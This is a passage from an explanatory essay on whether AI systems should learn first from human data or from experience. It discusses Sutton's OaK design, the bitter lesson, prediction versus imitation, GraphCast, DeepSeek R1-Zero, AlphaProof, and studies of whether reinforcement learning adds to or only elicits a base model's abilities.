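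The paper also isn't evidence against language models in particular, because the ant learned entirely from its own experience and still lost its plasticity. If continual backpropagation works at scale, developers could try it on a pretrained language model as easily as on a new agent.

### The OaK design

Sutton's alternative is an architecture called OaK ("options and knowledge"). An *option* is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the door". The knowledge is what the agent predicts will happen if it follows an option to the end. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features: every component learns continually; the agent learns a separate learning speed for each weight; and the agent keeps creating new abstractions, in five steps.

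Take a robot that starts out in a kitchen knowing nothing about kitchens.

1. It constructs a feature from its raw sensations, say the whistle of a kettle.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the whistle happen.
3. By trial and error it learns an option that solves the subproblem: fill the kettle, switch it on, wait.
4. It learns a model of that option, including how long it takes and what the kitchen is like afterwards.
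5. It plans with the model, treating "boil the kettle" as a single step on the way to something else.

The agent builds more abstract features from those that prove useful in planning, so boiling a kettle might one day be a small part of "make breakfast". No programmer chooses the subproblems. The Tech reports that Sutton hopes the core of such a design might fit into about five pages of code.

Nobody has yet built OaK at scale. Sutton told his MIT audience in May 2026 that the main reason he could show no large examples was that OaK needs reliable continual learning, and "we don't have it yet". Evaluating the starting-point claim therefore means comparing language models, which have known faults and a long record of results, with OaK, whose attractive properties no large system has yet demonstrated.

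### What the bitter lesson says

Sutton has no working rival to language models, so much of his confidence comes from history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods using growing computing power win in the end, by a large margin. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then stalls and a method based on search and learning overtakes theirs.

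His examples follow that pattern. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, the same approach succeeded in Go, with self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

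The people who build language models admire this essay. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to the Sutton interview, that it is "a bit of biblical text" in their circles, and that researchers ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves automatically with added computation. They assume that language models qualify, since the models get better as computing grows.

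Sutton partly agrees, telling Patel that language models clearly use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add experience, Sutton said there was "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always had been. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

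So the historical argument is more about researchers' habits than about machines, and it depends on what counts as human knowledge. The losing systems in the 2019 essay contained rules and features that researchers designed by hand. The winning speech recognition systems learned from "huge training sets" of recorded human speech. So by the essay's own account, learning from human data has won at least once. But Sutton can point to his call for agents that can discover as we do, not ones "which contain what we have discovered", and a language model fits the second description rather well. The essay supports both readings because Sutton didn't have to choose between them in 2019.

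Karpathy concedes part of the criticism. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports his view that today's leading models involve human choices at every stage and are not one clean algorithm to unleash on the world. But he doubts the usual counterexamples. Go is a closed game with fixed rules. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases him as saying that animals don't start from nothing, because evolution has already given them a great deal.

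That directly answers the idea that an intelligent system should begin without prior knowledge. Karpathy's best-known image is a less complete answer. In a passage that Willison quotes, he says we are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, that they arise from imitating what people put on the internet, and that we should make them more animal-like over time. This explains why language models needn't learn as animals do, but it leaves open whether such a model can be turned into something that learns for itself, which Sutton denies.

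Sutton has since sounded less absolute. At MIT he said that we will "just have to see" whether another approach supersedes language models, and he had already told Patel that the bitter lesson describes one 70-year period and needn't hold for the next. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview he gave his impression that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. That figure might correspond to his picture of an agent with four parts (a policy, a value function, a perception component and a world model), with the language model supplying one. If so, his practical disagreement with Patel is narrower than "dead end" suggests, and is about whether the other three parts can be added to a language model or have to develop together from the start.

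## The argument that predicting human data is not capped at human ability

Several researchers who helped build language models, and some who fear them, think Sutton is wrong to describe a language model as a mimic of the people who wrote its training text. They argue that next-token training trains a model to predict text, which can take more ability than writing it did. If so, a model that reaches human level can still lower its loss by becoming more capable.

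### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in the post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a list of numbers on the internet, each the product of two primes and followed by those primes. A line might read "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote it only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first, and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

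Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't learn to factor such large numbers. He uses the example to argue that an author's ability doesn't limit how hard the text is to predict. A journalist reports who won an election after the result is known, but a model without that information has to forecast the election to predict the winner's name. Similarly, researchers write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict what they found.

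He applies the same reasoning to human error. Suppose an actress knows you well enough to predict which mistakes you will make. When she plays you on stage she makes your mistakes, but that doesn't mean she is as error-prone as you are.

If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, gives a medical example. A doctor writes that a patient became confused on the third day and that the patient's blood ammonia level was normal. The doctor read "normal" off a laboratory result, but a model has to guess it from the rest of the report. If the model favoured "elevated", training adjusts its weights to slightly strengthen whatever in the model favoured "normal". Over many reports, the model can lower its loss by learning some medicine.

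AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter, gives the hypothetical example of doctors writing up cases of a new disease. They note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that predicts such notes well enough would have to learn how the disease progresses, even if none of the doctors could explain it.

Yudkowsky's post ends with the bolder claim that the task GPT models train on is harder than being a human. One reader replied that the post was comparing two different types of thing, since brains also learn by predicting their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Scott Alexander makes a related comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Yudkowsky answered the reader that he had only meant to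 rebut the idea that a system whose job is to imitate people has no use for abilities people lack. The objection doesn't refute this narrower claim, which is enough for the argument that predicting human data is not capped at human ability.

### Asking for a wiser writer

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March 2023 that text is "a projection of the world", according to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that compressing text well requires some representation of the process that produced it. Later that month he told Patel how a model could use this representation to go beyond the people who wrote its training text. He suggested asking the model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the model might extrapolate from what it has learned from ordinary people about how thoughts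 and ideas lead to behaviour.

The chess position shows how this could begin. Seventy percent of players found the best move, and an imitator that had no information about them could not get its loss below 0.61. If half the players are strong and find the move 95% of the time, and the other half find it 45% of the time, the average is still 70%. But a model that can tell from a player's earlier moves which group she belongs to can reach a loss of about 0.44, so training pushes it to learn the difference. If someone asks that model to play like a strong player, it wins 58% of its games, compared with 48% for an imitator of the average player.

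That only brings the model up to the level of the strong players in the record. Next-token training helps much less with Sutskever's wiser person, who is better than any of them. No games by such a player exist, so no error corrects the model's predictions of how she would play. The model may have learned what makes strong players strong and be able to extend it, or it may have learned how people write about genius and imitate it. Sutskever limited his claim, saying that this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

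He also told Patel that the paradigm at the time would go very far but was probably not quite the form general intelligence would take. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

### Building ability and drawing it out

An ability that a model gains this way may not show in ordinary use, since a base model asked to continue an amateur's game should play like an amateur. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI sees later training as the way to bring out such abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI published its loss figures, he argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

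A compressor and a predictor are equivalent because the better a token is predicted, the fewer bits it takes to store. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. In Pachocki's simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a compressor on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to elicit abilities that the model already has. He calls the pretrained model the "intelligence substrate".

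His evidence is a sequence of abilities that appeared as the loss fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, writing out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI saw that ability before it developed the training that produced today's reasoning models. A later model, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, began to resolve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been posing for more than a year.

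GPT-4 is the best support for Pachocki's account, because the ability came before the training that strengthened it. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because he does not compare the model that produced them with its base model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the ability came from pretraining. He also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves capability without lowering perplexity. His measure, perplexity, therefore misses something important, and he leaves open how much that contributes.

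This matters for the ceiling claim because a system that proves a new theorem could be evidence for either side. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained from prediction, the theorem is evidence that human data can take a model past the human record, but if it teaches the model something new, the theorem is evidence for Silver and Sutton. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that compare what the same base model can do before and after reinforcement learning.

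### Choices and measurements

The medical report contains *behavioural data*, which record what people said or did, such as the doctor's decision to order a blood test. It also contains *observational data*, which record what happened in the world, such as the ammonia level. The argument for a ceiling is much stronger for behavioural data.

A machine that learns to predict people's choices does best by reproducing them, mistakes included, as the chess imitator did. When a machine learns to predict measurements, its predictions are scored against what happened, so its loss is lowest when it gives each outcome the probability that the available information supports. It can keep improving after it passes the best human forecaster.

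A chess database holds both kinds, because it records the moves and who won. In the version of the position where only 30% of players find the best move, a machine that copies the moves will blunder most of the time. A machine that learns to predict the result from the move will learn that the best move wins more often. If it then plays that move, it wins 60% of its games, even though most players in the database got the position wrong and the machine had never played before.

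Silver and Sutton's objection to human raters doesn't apply to the second machine, since its training doesn't use anyone's opinion of the move. Their worry about inherited error is also weaker here, because the column of results shows that the blunder loses even if everyone believes it is the better move.

### Forecasting the weather from records

Weather records are purely observational, which makes them a clean test. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2017. The records came from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which combines past observations with a physical model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere at regular intervals. GraphCast predicts the state six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. It then feeds each prediction back in until it has a ten-day forecast.

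HRES, the best single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is produced by a supercomputer that solves the equations governing the weather. On weather from 2018, which GraphCast had not seen in training, GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. HRES draws on decades of work by physicists and meteorologists, but GraphCast did better by learning from records of past weather, with no equations of motion built in.

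Physics still contributed, because the reanalysis relies on a physical model and GraphCast starts each forecast from a reconstruction of the current atmosphere. But observations keep correcting the reanalysis, so the network learned how the atmosphere had moved, including where the equations alone would have been wrong.

Weather more extreme than anything in the record is a harder test. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The error grew with the margin over the old record, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural limit.

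Van Velthoven and colleagues think the training objective explains much of this. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 41. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 40. That is the best forecast by this measure, but it means the model never predicts a record on such days. Testing it only on the days that reached 42 makes it look even worse.

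Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, so they can give the record a 50% chance. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on new local records set in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four did better on heat records, by 18% to 34%, and on cold records, by 34% to 41%. Ten days ahead, they did only 2% to 10% better on heat records. Three of the four also did better on wind records two days ahead, but the fourth, the smallest model, did 29% worse.

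These gains depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used the European Centre's operational analyses instead of ERA5, three of the models generally lost their advantage at the old heat record, though they mostly regained it at more extreme temperatures, where there were few cases to test. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues used the operational analyses both to start every forecast and to check it. Of the heat records set in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, while only 9% to 17% were hotter than every forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models still scored better than the corrected ensemble on heat extremes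 overall.

Predicting a local record is also a milder test of extrapolation than it sounds, because these models train on data from the whole globe, and a temperature never recorded in northern France may be ordinary in southern Spain. Still, the results count against the idea that a system trained only on past data must fail on anything outside that data.

### Proteins and published findings

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from observational data in the same way. It trained on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures that laboratories had worked out, mostly by crystallography. At the 2018 round of a contest to predict recently solved structures, it beat 97 competitors, and a redesigned version did far better in 2020. The biologists who reported the structures had measured them and usually could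 not have worked them out from the sequences, so AlphaFold was learning to predict measurements rather than to copy biologists.

The database imposes a limit, separate from human skill, because it over-represents proteins that laboratories can produce, purify and crystallise. The system therefore has less data to learn from about other proteins.

Language models train mostly on text, which mixes reports about the world with everything else people write. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could still learn to predict the world from it. They took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and had experts write a second version of each that changed the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases", but kept the background and methods. They counted the version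 with lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, as the model's choice. They also asked 171 people, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and academic staff, to pick the real abstract.

The models averaged 81.4% and the people 63.4%. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only the fifth of people who rated their expertise on each item highest. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' margin over chance was nearly twice that of this top fifth.

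The researchers tested the models for memorisation and found no signs of it. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or the test abstracts, also beat the experts. When the models were given only the sentences that differed, their scores fell sharply, so they were using the background and methods to judge the result.

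Base models did better than the versions tuned for chat, so reinforcement learning can't explain the result, and this is the most useful detail for the ceiling claim. The models' difficulty scores for the items also had a correlation of 0.75 with one another but only 0.15 with the experts', which isn't what one would expect if the models had copied expert intuition.

This is good evidence against a ceiling at the level of the typical expert, but only on one narrow task. Choosing between two results is much easier than proposing one, and the altered abstracts might carry faint traces of editing that a language model can detect. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test, so a high score need not mean that a model reads a study as a scientist does. The test also measures which results get published. If journals prefer positive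 findings, a model can score higher by learning that preference, without understanding the brain any better.

### Where the argument stops

Yudkowsky's argument is about which abilities would lower the loss, but training may not produce them. One of his critics pointed out that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what would lower its loss. A model has a limited number of weights and limited computation for each token. It also gains little from a skill that matters for only a few tokens, because the loss is an average over all of them. A language model that learned to forecast elections, for example, would improve its predictions of very few words. Similarly, GraphCast's weak spots were mostly in the stratosphere, where its training gave errors the least weight.

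Predicting one token well also doesn't guarantee a good long answer. Another reader of the post described LeCun's argument that each token a model generates takes it a little further from the human text it learned on. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues as if that were true, and its later moves stop making sense. Other readers replied that people also make mistakes mid-thought and go back to fix them. Today's reasoning models can do this too, as in Patel's mathematics example. But they have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough.

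Records also cannot directly show the result of an action nobody took. If no player tried the best move, the chess database has no results for it. If only strong players tried it, the results are misleading, as the hospital notes were about the drug, because those players would have won more often anyway. Learning the underlying mechanism can sometimes make up for the missing data. Engineers can calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand because they know how steel behaves under load. An untried drug still needs a trial because its mechanism is rarely known that well.

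A weather forecaster avoids most of this difficulty because the forecast doesn't change the weather. An agent that treats patients or runs a company has to predict the effects of its own choices, and Sutton says a language model lacks the knowledge to do that.

Text adds a further complication because people choose and record the observations in it. A doctor orders an ammonia test only after suspecting something, writes down the results that seem to matter, and reports what happened to the patient under the treatment she gave. To predict the whole report, a model has to learn about both the patient's liver and the doctor's habits, and the loss does not distinguish between them. When doctors measure carefully, the model can learn things that no single doctor knows, but it also learns their expectations if they write down what they expected to see.

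## The position that human data comes first and reinforcement learning second

Many people who build language models agree with Silver and Sutton about the value of experience but still start from human text. They hold the view Patel put to Sutton, that imitation supplies reasonable first attempts and reward then reinforces the ones that succeed. This view is compatible with the necessity claim, and even with the ceiling claim for systems that only imitate. It conflicts only with the starting-point claim.

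The method depends on the model getting answers right some of the time, and the arithmetic of a single training update shows why.

### One update, step by step

For example, a model might make eight attempts at a competition problem whose answer is 204. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. A program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is 204 and 0 otherwise. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. The *advantage* of an attempt is its score minus this average, which is +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.

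Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. In symbols, the change in the weights is proportional to

Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *x* is the question, *y*ᵢ is the *i*th attempt, *A*ᵢ is its advantage, π is the probability the model gives that attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. The two pushes up add to 1.5 and the six pushes down also add to 1.5, so the update shifts probability from wrong attempts to right ones. The next time the model meets this question, or one like it, it might succeed three times in eight.

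DeepSeek uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In this example the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.7 and −0.6. The division gives rare successes more weight: a lone right answer among sixteen gets an advantage of nearly 4, while each right answer in a group that is half right gets 1. GRPO also limits how much the model gains from changing an attempt's probability in one update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an older copy of itself.

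If all eight attempts are wrong, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the sum is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of attempts a "zero-advantage group" and points out that the questions a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce one. How often this happens depends on how good the model already is.

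| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that eight attempts include a right one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

A network with random weights, producing random tokens, would fall far below the last row of the table on any problem that needs a page of working. Pretraining moves the model up the table until it succeeds often enough to learn from reward. This is a strong argument that a learner needs some early successes, but it doesn't show that they have to come from human text. A learner could also begin with problems easy enough to solve by luck and move on to harder ones. Sutton's position depends on this working in fields as broad as the ones language models already cover.

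### R1-Zero and R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how little human guidance a model needs after pretraining. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and called the result R1-Zero. The questions came from fields such as mathematics, coding and logic, where a program could check the result. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The model earned reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

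Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of its sixteen answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and abandon one approach for another.

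Guo and colleagues describe this as the model's "self-evolution", but in their appendix they credit much of it to human data. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had seen many worked solutions. They write that this lets it produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from other capable systems. They conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing will bring it out, which is close to the view Patel described.

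R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 for people to use. Human annotators and another language model rewrote a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more natural style, and the base model learned to imitate the rewritten versions. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

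| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating the rewritten solutions | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The middle column describes a model trained only by imitation. After training on a few thousand examples, it scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model at the start of R1-Zero's training. Imitation can evidently pass on a great deal of ability once reinforcement learning has produced good examples to imitate. The model still did worse than R1-Zero in mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

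R1-Zero gives Sutton some support too. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions, which often leave out the steps where people reflect and check, hold a model back. R1-Zero, trained without human demonstrations, did better than R1 on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA. But R1 differed in several other ways, including a reward for keeping to one language that slightly lowered performance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human examples. R1 was also much better at programming and following instructions.

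### What AlphaProof owed to people

AlphaProof is a better test of how far experience can go, because its checker is close to perfect. Silver and Sutton mention only one human contribution, the hundred thousand or so proofs it started from. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a later *Nature* paper on which Silver is an author, gives the full account and lists more human contributions.

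AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Its actions are *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. Each tactic reduces its reward by one point, so shorter proofs score better. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to follow. The estimate is a value function, which R1 lacked. Lean computes the exact result of each action, so the system never has to learn a world model.

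Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate people on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Each example pairs a stage in a human proof with the tactic the person used next. Silver and Sutton give a smaller number, a hundred thousand, probably because they count proofs rather than steps.

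The practice problems also came from people, though indirectly. Every game of Go begins from the same empty board, and players can reach every other position from there. Mathematics has no such starting position, so an agent needs a large and varied supply of statements to prove. The developers collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and a model based on Google's Gemini translated them into about 80 million Lean statements.

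AlphaProof could learn even from a translation that turned a true statement into a false one, because the system randomly assigned it to prove or disprove each statement, and it could disprove the false one. People supplied the topics and much of the difficulty, while AlphaProof found most of the proofs itself. A hundred thousand human proofs against a hundred million generated ones is a fair comparison of proofs, but it leaves out the million human problems behind the generated proofs.

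For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after its main training. Another model wrote variations on the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry. AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, 43.7% with twelve hours of search, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of training on variations.

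At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each took two to three days, far longer than contestants had. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

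AlphaProof began its main training with a network that had only imitated people, so its starting score measures what imitation alone achieved. Its score on problems it had not trained on then improved steadily, ending far ahead of earlier provers, and it needed much less search to reach a given score. This is strong evidence that experience adds something to imitation where a program can check every step, but much weaker evidence that human data should come first. Testing that claim would require a version of AlphaProof that began without human text and practised on the same problems. Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics requires inventing new ones.

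### How much of the computing goes to reinforcement learning

Patel expects most future computing to go into learning from experience, and Silver and Sutton's chapter has a chart in which reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the field's effort and computing. They call the chart a sketch, and it does not plot measured data. Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing, but for two of the systems described here they published enough detail for a rough estimate.

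DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in all. If every attempt had run to the maximum length, which DeepSeek doubled late in training, the total would be about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining figure. Each token takes more computing in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate it before training on it. But most attempts were probably much shorter than the limit, since DeepSeek's later collection of worked mathematics solutions averaged about 6,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning therefore probably took no more than a few percent of R1-Zero's total computing. Epoch AI's estimate that R1 generated trillions of tokens also looks too high, unless later training stages added far more than R1-Zero's run.

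AlphaProof is at the other extreme. Reinforcement learning almost certainly used most of its compute, not counting the Gemini model that translated the problems. Its main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. One pass through its 300 billion pretraining tokens took about one six-hundredth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model, estimated roughly by multiplying tokens by the number of parameters in use.

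We can't infer much about the proportions of human data and reinforcement learning from the order in which a developer uses them. R1-Zero was, by computing cost, mostly a product of pretraining, whereas AlphaProof was mostly a product of experience. Neither figure shows the proportions in the leading models of 2026. R1-Zero's comes from a run whose results DeepSeek first published in January 2025, and developers have had time to use more reinforcement learning since.

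### Adding ability or drawing it out

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could reflect new ability or *elicitation*, in which training makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Elicitation would fit the account Jakub Pachocki gave for OpenAI.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for the difference in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The share of problems solved within *k* attempts, called pass@k, measures reliability when *k* is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when *k* is in the hundreds.

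Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them in 1% of attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the model's success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with one attempt | 1% | 30% |
| Expected score with 256 attempts | 92% | 50% |

The trained model scores thirty times higher on an ordinary test, but it can now solve only one of the two problems. If reinforcement learning mainly draws out ability the base model already has, the base model should catch up when given more attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches new ability, the trained model should stay ahead, because it can solve problems that the base model fails no matter how many times it tries.

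Yue and colleagues compared language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems that combine images with text. They used trained versions that others had released for mathematics and programming, and did the training themselves for images. The starting models for programming and images had already been through some fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning on a raw base model is unstable for those tasks. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but on every benchmark the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

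The researchers tested other explanations for this result. A model that attempts a mathematics problem hundreds of times might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so they read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid argument, and the trained model solved 25, 23 of them with at least one valid argument. Lucky guesses were therefore not the main reason for the base model's success. The trained models also produced less varied answers, so the researchers increased the randomness of their output to match the base models'. This helped a little, but the base models still did better.

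The researchers also looked directly for new reasoning in two ways. On the 2024 AIME, the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. They also measured how likely the base model was to give the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled answers it was already likely to give. This second check is the weakest part of the case because it used only two problems.

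Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's long solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. Distillation resembles R1's first stage, and the result is awkward for Silver and Sutton because in this experiment imitation broadened what a model could do, while reinforcement learning didn't. Their defenders can answer that the imitated solutions came from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

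The experiment also showed that even if reinforcement learning can only elicit abilities the base model already has, there is still much left to elicit. In one comparison of six training algorithms, the base model's score with 256 attempts was more than 40 points higher than any trained model's score with one attempt.

### What many attempts can and cannot measure

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a model will eventually produce any text if it tries often enough, so no result can show that a problem is impossible for the base model. A limit of 256 attempts is a practical cutoff, but it doesn't cleanly separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only about a 23% chance of solving it within 256.

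A person asking for help usually can't check hundreds of answers to find the right one, so a base model that is right 1% of the time is of little use to them. Raising that rate to 60% is a large gain for the user, even if it counts as elicitation.

The distinction between improving existing abilities and creating new ones also weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 60 steps, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in two billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raised its success rate on each step to 98%, it would complete the task about 30% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but on a test with a realistic number of attempts, the improvement would look like a new ability.

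Yue and colleagues tested models mostly on self-contained problems with a single answer, so their result applies less directly to agents that work for hours. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have produced so little that was new partly because the models did not interact repeatedly with an environment. They also leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. When they raised the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better, but the base model still overtook it.

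### Attempts to go past the base model

Cai and colleagues review several replies to this result. Some researchers judge the reasoning in each attempt as well as the final answer, and find that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. Others report that longer and more carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model solves. This suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to the training runs they studied. One of the programming models in their study was trained for 832 steps, whereas R1-Zero was trained for 10,400.

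Cai and colleagues took a different approach, aimed at the groups where every attempt fails. They had a model try each problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that were just out of reach, and trained it to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to them. They then applied ordinary GRPO to a mix of problems chosen so that the model would succeed often enough to learn. They did this three times, measuring again at the start of each round how many attempts each problem took.

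They tested the method on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two years of the AIME and a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The new method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models.

This is good evidence that a model can go beyond what its base model can do with the same number of attempts, after only a little teaching (about sixty problems over three rounds). It also shows how the argument for human data first might work at a smaller scale. Imitation gives the model its first success on a hard problem, and reward makes that success reliable. But the new reasoning came from outside the model, so the method doesn't work on problems that no teacher can solve, which are the ones that matter for going past the human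 record. AlphaProof's variations on a hard problem are one alternative, because they let a system build up to the problem from easier versions it can already solve.

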